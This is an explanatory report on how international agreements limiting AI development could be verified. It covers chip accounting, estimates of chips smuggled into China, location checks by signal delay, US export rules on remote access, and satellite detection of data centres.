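# What Can and Cannot Be Verified About AI Development

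## What would an AI agreement need to have verified?

In international agreements, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreed rule. States have done this with nuclear material and nuclear weapons for decades, and since about 2023 a small number of researchers have been studying whether states could do it with artificial intelligence. If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of the models their companies train, or to test every new model for certain dangers before release, each government would need a way to check that the other was complying. How hard that would be depends largely on what they promise, because a building full of chips is harder to hide than a finished AI model, which is a file.

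Monitoring is narrower than verification and consists only of collecting data, such as satellite photographs or meter readings. Enforcement comes after verification and means acting on a finding, for instance with sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, keeps these steps separate. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how. A state lists the nuclear material at a facility by type, quantity, form and place. Inspectors take their own measurements, while other staff collect news reports, trade data and information volunteered by other states. All of this is monitoring. In the verification step, analysts compare the sources and conclude, roughly once a year, whether the state is meeting its obligations. The agency does not punish violators. It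 refers apparent violations to states, mostly by reporting to the UN Security Council, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). That long working paper from the US research institute RAND is the most systematic treatment of the AI case, though it has not yet been peer-reviewed.

Verification can overlap with deciding what counts as a violation and with enforcement. A state's refusal to admit inspectors does not prove a violation, but the parties can agree in advance to treat it as one. A chip that blocks prohibited work would both verify compliance and enforce the agreement.

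In 2026 the question moved from research into politics. In July, employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI development. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown and named a joint "speed limit" with China as a long-term aim, though a very difficult one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on Fox News that China had already rejected slowing down and that Washington could not check a Chinese promise anyway. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes him as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*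 (Berkowitz, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general. Xi asked that AI stay under human control, while Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Bessent afterwards described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions, but the US broadcaster VOA noted that it appears in no written statement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

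No binding international agreement caps AI training, pauses it or makes it conditional on tests, so there is nothing to verify yet. Research on verification concerns rules that states might one day adopt, and Baker and colleagues list some possible ones. States could require regular tests of the most capable models for risks to international security, or a halt to work on any model whose risks look unmanageable. They could require developers to disclose how much computing went into each model, or to share access to it with other countries. Much of the checking is the same whichever rule they pick. Someone has to establish which models, data and code a developer actually used, and then run the tests that the rule requires.

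A state can also follow a rule exactly and leave the danger in place. Inspectors might confirm that a model was trained with less computing than some limit, but inspections cannot establish whether models below the limit are safe.

### How a model is made, and what each stage leaves behind

Making an AI model starts with manufacturing chips. A designer such as Nvidia sends its chip designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, estimates that one foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Buyers install thousands or hundreds of thousands of chips in data centres, along with power supply, cooling and the cabling that lets many chips work on one problem.

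Pre-training, the first large training run, then occupies much of such a site, often for months. The chips process an enormous collection of text and other data. At each step the model predicts what comes next, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make it up, to make its predictions slightly better. The chips have to exchange partial results constantly, so developers link them with very fast connections, and a device on the cables could reveal something about the work.

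Post-training turns this raw predictor into a usable product. Developers show it examples of good answers, train it to refuse certain requests and reward it for solving problems that a program can grade. Some of this work takes a handful of chips for a day. Other parts can take a large share of all the computing used for the model, particularly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to good scores.

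All this produces a file of weights, which for a leading model ranges from hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes. Deployment means loading that file onto chips, perhaps in another country, and running the model to answer requests (inference). Meanwhile, researchers think of better training methods, test them in experiments and write the successful ones into code.

| Stage | Physical size | Trace it leaves | Can anyone copy or move it unseen? |
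|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | A few very large factories; one chip fits in a bag | Factory output, sales records, shipments | Not the factories. Single chips, yes, and smugglers have done it |
| Data centre | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of chips, with power and cooling to match | Construction, grid connection, heat, staff | Hardly, for one large site; more easily if the owner spreads the chips over many small ones |
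| Pre-training | Much of a large site, for months | Power use, traffic between chips, logs, saved intermediate versions of the model | Hard to move, but the operator may pass it off as other work |
| Post-training | Anything from a few chips to a large site | The same kinds of trace, often fainter | Yes, for small runs |
| Weights | A file that fits on a few ordinary drives | Access logs; network traffic if the file leaves the site | Yes, and the original stays where it was |
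| Deployment | One or a few servers for a private copy; many thousands of chips for a public service | Public products and customer traffic; little or nothing for a private copy | Yes, at small scale |
| Research | People, code and experiments of every size | Papers, hiring, computing used in experiments | Yes; a researcher can carry an idea out of the building in her head |

Almost all the large physical objects in AI development come early in the process. A government that wants to check a rule on factories or data centres can look for the buildings. If it wants to control a finished model, which has no physical form, the most it can usually hope to find is the hardware that produced the model or runs it.

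### Why proposals start with chips

Proposals for AI agreements measure computing in two units. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and measures work done. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips, introduced in 2022, that would match a given stock of hardware. At its rated peak, one H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the kind of arithmetic typically used in training.

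Anyone who knows the running time can convert between H100e and FLOP. A single H100 at full speed would need 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years, to reach the European threshold. Chips seldom run at their full rated speed during training. At a third of that speed, about 4,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. Baker and colleagues limit their subject to roughly this scale, considering only "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months. H100e is a rough measure, though, because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two sites with the same H100e can differ quite a lot in the models they could train.

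The UN board gives five reasons for focusing on computing power. Developers depend on it, and the amount used to train leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade. It is detectable, because large-scale development needs big clusters in physical buildings. It is excludable, meaning that one party can keep another from having it, which is impossible with an algorithm that has been copied. It is quantifiable, in operations per second among other measures. Finally, few companies make the chips or own them in quantity, so fewer parties need to agree to a scheme.

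A verifier can account for AI chips with less intrusion than electricity or algorithms, two alternatives that Baker and colleagues considered. Electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean monitoring most of an economy. Algorithms and data take up so little space that inspectors would have to look everywhere. AI chips are specialised enough to single out and bulky enough to find.

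Software has none of these properties. A party that surrenders one copy of a model's weights may have kept another, and an inspector who finds no copy has learned little. Having the weights is also not enough to determine what the model will do. The UN board's scientists say that even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models, and that current techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not reliable enough to convince another party. They think other things can be checked now or soon, including the amount of computing, its location and how it is split between training and inference.

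Relying on chips to verify an agreement also has problems. Because access to chips can be denied, countries have reason to fight over them, and the United States already restricts their sale to China. The owner of the chips may also not be the one using them. The UN board warned that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction to evade checks that rely on location. In November 2026, CNA reported, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The most serious gap is small-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues leave largely outside their scheme, partly because checking it would mean intruding on modest computer clusters and even consumer hardware. They concede that a leading model may not need to run at scale to be dangerous.

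### The four tasks

Baker and colleagues assume that each party first declares its large stocks of AI chips and what it has used them for. In this literature, "declared" means reported to the verifier by the party itself. The verifier then has four tasks to determine whether the declarations are true and complete and whether the declared activities are permitted.

1. **Declared uses are as claimed.** A developer might report that a cluster spent the spring training one model when it was really training another. The verifier has to confirm that the declared models and outputs came from the declared work.
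2. **Declared models have the required properties.** A developer might also report truthfully and still be in breach, say by declaring a model trained on prohibited biological data and hoping that nobody examines the data.
3. **Known sites are fully accounted for.** A declared data centre may do its declared work and something else besides, so the verifier has to show that no large block of its computing is missing from the books.
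4. **No hidden sites exist.** The verifier has to be confident that the party has no undeclared data centre, and no large collection of chips scattered over many small places that could do the same job.

If all four hold, all large-scale computing in the country is declared and follows the rules. In practice, a verifier will never be certain of any of the four. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that might be enough, but the level needed depends on what a violator could gain before the others react.

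Verification detects violations about as well as the weakest of the four tasks allows, because a government that has decided to cheat will pick the route on which it is least likely to be caught. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but would find a hidden data centre only three times in ten. Then the chance of catching a determined cheat is about three in ten, and better checks on declarations will not raise it. The real chance could be slightly higher, since a secret data centre costs far more than a false entry in a log and the cheat may prefer the cheaper route despite the risk. It could also be lower, since a cheat could hide a little computing at declared sites and a little more at undeclared ones, with each amount too small to notice. Baker and colleagues propose leaving a margin by setting the threshold for each task at,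 for example, half of the amount that would matter overall.

Not every agreement needs all four tasks. If the parties only promise to run a certain safety test on the models they declare, a verifier can do much of the job with the first two. A training cap or a pause also requires the third and fourth, because the verifier must check that nothing prohibited has happened anywhere. The agreements that would restrain AI development most therefore depend most on finding undeclared activity.

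### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose gathering evidence through six "layers". Each is a family of methods that could, if fully built, cover all four tasks by itself, and a verifier would combine several of them.

Security features inside the chips make up one layer of verification. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could record what the chip does and sign the record with a key that the owner cannot read. This would give a fuller view of the chip's work than any other method. But the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and some existing chips might need replacing.

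Two further layers use separate devices attached to ordinary chips. Network taps, vetted by both sides, would intercept data passing between chips so that the verifier could check it against the declared work. Analog sensors inside the data centre would record physical quantities such as the chips' power use, which the verifier would use to estimate how much computing the site did in total. Separately, a small cluster that both sides trust would re-run samples of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared results. If the results match but the declared work accounts for only 70% of the estimated total, the owner would have to explain the other 30%.

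The remaining layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would give staff a safe way to report violations to the verifier, and formal interviews might reveal inconsistencies between colleagues' accounts. National intelligence services would continue to use human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations. Satellite images and published information are only supplements in this scheme because they are less robust.

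When layers of verification are independent, the chances of evading each one multiply. If a violation has a 50% chance of evading each of three layers, it has a one in eight chance of evading them all. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which seems fair for a power meter and a whistleblower but more doubtful for the three layers that rely on people. A small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews together, and would give foreign intelligence fewer people to recruit.

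The personnel layers need no new technology and intelligence services already operate, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three layers as unclear. They say the chip features, taps and sensors will probably be open to circumvention until research and infrastructure progress substantially. Through a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But those answers are still some way from a device that has withstood an attempt by a major power's engineers to fool it, and many of the devices have yet to be built.

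Experts disagree widely about how soon verification hardware will be good enough for use between rival states. The UN board collected estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, to reach production at scale, to outright impossibility. The board itself expects sophisticated on-chip methods to take a few years to reach enough of the world's chips, and suggests starting with self-reporting and hard-to-forge audit trails. So Sacks's "we can't verify" is close to right about the devices as they stood in 2026. It goes too far as a claim about all evidence, because Washington can already collect some without China's consent, though nobody has shown how much cheating that would catch.

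## Can the world's AI chips be counted?

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and has usually refused them. Several research groups have tried to estimate how many chips got there anyway. Their estimates are the best test so far of how well outsiders can count chips without help from the country that holds them. Under an agreement, states would declare their chips and admit inspectors, so a verifier would know more, but it would still have to do the same kind of accounting.

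### From wafers to a remainder

Counting chips starts at the factory. A foundry prints many processors on each wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across with room for about 60 processors as large as the H100's. Some are faulty, and foundries keep the share that work (the yield) secret. If outsiders know that a foundry processed 10,000 wafers but can only guess that the yield was between 50% and 80%, their estimate of its output ranges from 300,000 to 480,000 working processors.

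High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, provides a second way to count AI chips. An H100 uses five stacks, so a million stacks are enough for at most 200,000 H100s. If a country's declared processors need far more memory than its suppliers made, at least one of the figures is wrong.

Analysts mostly estimate the number of American chips from company accounts rather than wafer production. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates total sales from earnings reports, analysts and the press, then divides the chips among their buyers. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, so a chip can be counted weeks or months before anyone switches it on. The database puts a significant minority of chips under "Other", a category that includes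 dozens of small cloud companies. It credits rented chips to the company that owns them and does not track which country they are in. Epoch AI's separate map of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's estimated stock of AI chips.

Whatever the verifier cannot place at a known site is the remainder. Nuclear inspectors have a name for it, "material unaccounted for", and a formula:

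unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments out − stock found at the closing inventory

At a plant that handles plutonium as powder or solution, the measured amount almost never matches the records exactly, because instruments err and material sticks in the pipes. Inspectors therefore ask whether the gap is larger than measurement error would explain. At a large plant, even a gap within that error does little to rule out diversion. If 8 tonnes of plutonium pass through in a year and the measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. The agency adds seals and cameras partly for this reason.

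Chips are easier to count, at least in principle. Each one is a separate object with a serial number, so an honest inventory has no measurement error and any gap needs an explanation. The best-documented gap is at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. Megaspeed started with no GPUs and has no recorded shipments out, so about 50,000 are unaccounted for. Some may have been in transit or in a warehouse, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that the company has since announced an audit of all its restricted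 GPUs.

### How many chips were smuggled into China?

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, about a third of the country's AI computing capacity. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch reached the figure by examining both the supplying and receiving ends of the trade.

On the export side, the researchers added up public allegations, from indictments and investigative journalism, of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain. The total was about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that. US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e, and the Megaspeed gap adds about 111,000. The researchers then lowered the total to account for allegations that may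 be false or exaggerated and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100e.

At the Chinese end, they multiplied the number of dealers in smuggled chips by the number each might sell in a year. For 2024, they assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. They also allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median estimate of about 700,000 H100e. For both ends, they used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a range.

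The most important assumption is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI put it at about a quarter, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 250,000 H100e of the alleged total really reached China, the full amount smuggled would be about 310,000 H100e at a share of 80% and 2.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI says the evidence is not enough to tell which is closer. The two overall estimates roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, though less so than if they were fully independent, since some of the same cases bear on both. Averaging them also produced an interval narrower than either had alone.

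One news story can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public. In late 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed had helped move about $12 billion of Nvidia processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025, according to Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China*. Epoch AI's entry for the company was $1.7 billion. At the same price per unit of computing, $12 billion would buy about 780,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median for all smugglers together. The $12 billion is also more than twice the $4.6 billion of hardware that earlier reporting had found Megaspeed importing, though that figure was a minimum. Perhaps the company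 also handled chips that others had imported, or the Journal used black-market prices, but nobody outside the investigations can currently reconcile the numbers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that any of the company's chips were being diverted. He conceded at a congressional hearing on 1 December 2026 that Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, according to lawmakers quoted in The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026).

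### China's total, and the cluster that could hide in it

ChinaTalk tried to fill in the whole balance sheet for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

| Source of computing | Median estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
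| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague made a separate estimate based on how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and got almost the same total. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, attributes a fifth of China's supply to smuggling and nearly a quarter to renting, Hindustan Times reported in late 2026. Epoch AI puts the smuggled share at a third, but it counts only chips inside China. Without rented chips, the smuggled share is about 26% in the Institute's estimate and 25% in ChinaTalk's. The Institute and ChinaTalk disagree more about renting, which makes up 36% of ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their capacity served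 Chinese companies, and none would say.

Errors this large could hide clusters that matter to an agreement. A cluster of 100,000 H100e running at a third of its rated speed for three months would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 26 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. That cluster is 3.6% of ChinaTalk's total for China. The range around the total is 3 million H100e wide, equal to 30 such clusters, and the range around Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is equal to 13. To notice 100,000 missing H100e from the national total alone, a verifier would need a count accurate to about 3%. Noticing a cluster of 4,000, which could reach the EU threshold in three months, would require a count accurate to about 0.14%.

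Most of the remainder is probably not in a cluster. Journalists found many Chinese dealers selling a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, covers six and a half months of Chinese procurement contracts. It identified at least 56 restricted chips bought by universities and research institutes, often inside large mixed orders. Scattered chips like these cannot train a large model together unless someone gathers them up, and ChinaTalk doubts how usable smuggled chips are in large clusters, since Nvidia would not repair them. But a verifier who cannot locate the chips cannot rule out that someone has gathered them. National totals can show that one country has several times as much computing power as another, but they are far too rough to rule out a secret cluster.

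### Why one inspection is not enough

Inspectors with a register of serial numbers could do much better than analysts with company accounts, without looking at every chip. Suppose a third of the chips on a company's register are missing and inspectors ask to see ten at random. The chance that all ten are there is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. If only 5% are missing, a random sample of 60 will include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

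An inspection confirms only which chips are present on the day of the visit. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training a model on thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. According to the report, which cites six people familiar with the matter, suppliers legally shipped servers to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then allegedly took the servers apart, brought them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. They preferred small servers with eight chips each, which are easier to carry. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom data centres".

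If the account is true, the installers saw real chips in a real building and had no reason to complain. Their visit showed only where the chips were that day, and the smugglers could start moving them as soon as the installers left. Unannounced repeat visits would make this riskier, but an owner with several sites could still move the same servers from one to the next ahead of the inspectors. To prevent that, inspectors would have to check all the sites at once or seal the racks.

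Serial numbers also help trace chips after they have been diverted. In November 2026 Bloomberg identified a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, matched the numbers to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The match identified the buyer within days, but about a year after the sale, and only because the numbers had turned up in China. Gigabyte had export permits and the buyer's written promise not to resell. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reported that Malaysia admits it has no specific law against re-exporting the chips, and that its trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian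 buyers.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A verifier could also check a chip's location remotely between visits. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key built in at the factory and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to make the trip twice, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km of distance. If the answer arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km of Singapore. An answer from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km for each millisecond and place the chip within 750 km, which still rules out Shanghai.

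A cheater can delay a chip's answer to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer, because signals cannot travel faster than light. A quick answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. If the verifier cannot separate five milliseconds of signing time from travel time, the radius within which the chip could be grows by 500 km, so the method can distinguish Singapore from Shanghai but not two towns on either side of a border. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone extracted it, a small computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in China.

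On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software uses signal delay and other server data and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report, describes how a certificate in each chip signs readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, which Nvidia's servers check. Even if all 100,000 GPUs are Blackwells, at about 2.5 H100 equivalents each, they are little more than 1% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates leading chip designers have supplied.

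UDN's *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explained that the customer installs the software and that the chips contain no satellite positioning or remote off switch. Smugglers can therefore leave the software off. The verifier then knows which chip has stopped reporting and where it last reported, which is a good reason to send an inspector but does not reveal where the chip went.

A company imposed the requirement on its customers under pressure from Washington, where Congress is considering several bills to cut China off from advanced chips. No treaty obliges a state to let a foreign manufacturer track chips on its territory. China would be very unlikely to accept an American company as the only judge of where its chips are, so an agreement would need servers, and probably keys, that both sides trust.

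### Chips in one country, users in another

A complete list of chips and addresses would still not show who rents the chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on data centres in third countries that is meant to reach these renters (BIS (2026)). It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure in US export law. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

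The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and share work. It also covers chips already installed if the owner later starts renting them to such customers. Data centres that were already serving these customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

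The record-keeping is the most useful part of the rule for counting chips. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns those customers, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. If companies comply, Washington will have better evidence on the largest estimate in ChinaTalk's table, which has a very wide range. But the duty depends on what the exporter knows, and a customer can hide behind a shell company. As the rule is worded, a Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at every one. Those 7,000 chips would be awkward to use for one large training run but good for many smaller jobs.

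### Counting becomes harder when a state makes its own chips

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from outside China. Nvidia publishes financial accounts, Taiwanese companies record serial numbers, customs offices log shipments and American prosecutors question suspects. As China replaces foreign chips with its own, fewer of these records will exist. UBS, a bank, expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. American chip restrictions are speeding up the switch. Alibaba says it is training its next models on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (AFP, in The Straits Times).

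For Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to estimate about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Together these are equivalent to about 700,000 H100s if they perform as advertised, which outsiders have had little chance to test. Company reports and share prospectuses help in estimating the smaller producers' output, but Beijing could restrict what these companies publish.

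Chip manufacturing could change quickly without outsiders noticing. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, has limited capacity and is expanding slowly. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only about a fifth of its output is usable. If CXMT doubled that share, the same factory and machines would supply memory for twice as many chips, and satellite photographs would not show the change.

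A Chinese verifier would face a milder version of this problem in the United States. Google designs its own AI chips, and Epoch AI has to infer their number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. If Google and its supplier were one private firm, that revenue evidence would not be available.

If inspectors had access, future production might be the easiest part to verify. Only a few factories in China can make such processors, and inspectors at their gates could compare the wafers going in with the chips coming out and register each chip before it left. These checks would miss chips that had already left. If Huawei has made 650,000 of the 910C and China declared 550,000, the missing 100,000 would amount to about 77,000 H100e. To detect them, inspectors would have to compare old production records with other evidence, if China handed the records over, or find the buildings where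 the chips are running.

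## Could a secret AI data centre stay hidden?

A verifier who cannot account for every chip can look for the buildings that house them. AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the building, usually through equipment that satellites can photograph. This makes the largest sites very hard to hide. But a much smaller site can still matter to an agreement, and its owner might split it among several locations.

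### From fans to chips

Epoch AI runs a public database of 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers usually first hear of a site from a company announcement, a news story or another database. They then search satellite images for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. They get further details from permits. American authorities normally require an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and size, the address and the owner.

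To estimate a site's power, the researchers count the cooling units, measure the fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimates 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure stated in a permit.

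Most estimates are less precise. In theory, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, because operators can run the same equipment at different settings, but Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Its researchers once wrongly calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips and have no obvious fans outside.

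Converting power to H100e requires knowing which chips are inside, and no photograph shows that. Epoch AI infers the chip type from what the owner was buying shortly before the site opened. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used this method on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They excluded one group of buildings that had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips and estimated 286 MW of IT power in the other four. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, reported two cross-checks in *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*: the substation can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW.

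Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. One satellite image showed water vapour over a cooling tower, and another showed coloured "ghosts" of the fans, which appear when the blades are moving because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. The three buildings have about 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and Cottier and Bye estimate that they hold the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

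Even this range is based on Huawei chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee needs about 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100e. At that efficiency, 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e, and the buildings could look the same from above.

### Known sites and unknown ones

Horinger is a test of how well outsiders can estimate a site's size. Finding it was easier than finding a secret site would be, because Huawei publicised the campus and officials held a ceremony when land clearing began in October 2023.

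Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, some 15% of the computing capacity that chip companies had delivered worldwide. By November 2026 Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 45%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI generally starts with the largest sites, leaves out most that opened before 2024 and acknowledges that it can miss those below 100 MW. A verifier would still have to distinguish sites that are merely unlisted from those that are deliberately hidden.

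The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation known for tracking nuclear weapons, has used satellite images to study data centres. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained image analyst followed the construction of one in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had been seeking permits for 15. The company later removed the extra turbines.

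In both cases the analysts knew where to look. The study rates satellites as good for tracking construction but poor for finding unknown data centres, because the buildings can look too generic to recognise. That judgement applies to commercial images in visible light, which cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each and are useless under cloud. A government could photograph a whole country repeatedly with better satellites, though how much better they would be at finding data centres is secret. Thermal images may also help. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but the Federation's study leaves thermal imaging to future research.

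### What 100,000 H100e would look like

A site of 100,000 H100e was the largest in the world in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A site that size is now less than a tenth as large as Colossus 2, but about as large as the cluster xAI used to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025.

How visible a secret data centre would be depends on its chips. The table scales down Colossus 2, which runs mainly on Nvidia chips, and scales up Horinger, which needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. It adds 20% to 40% for cooling and other overheads, as Epoch AI does, and assumes cooling towers like those in Omaha, at about 30 MW each, and enough 2.5 MW generators to carry the full load.

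| For 100,000 H100e | Recent Nvidia chips | Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 85 MW | 210 MW |
| Power for the whole site | 100 to 120 MW | 250 to 290 MW |
| Cooling towers | 3 or 4 | 7 to 10 |
| Backup generators | 40 to 48 | 100 to 118 |

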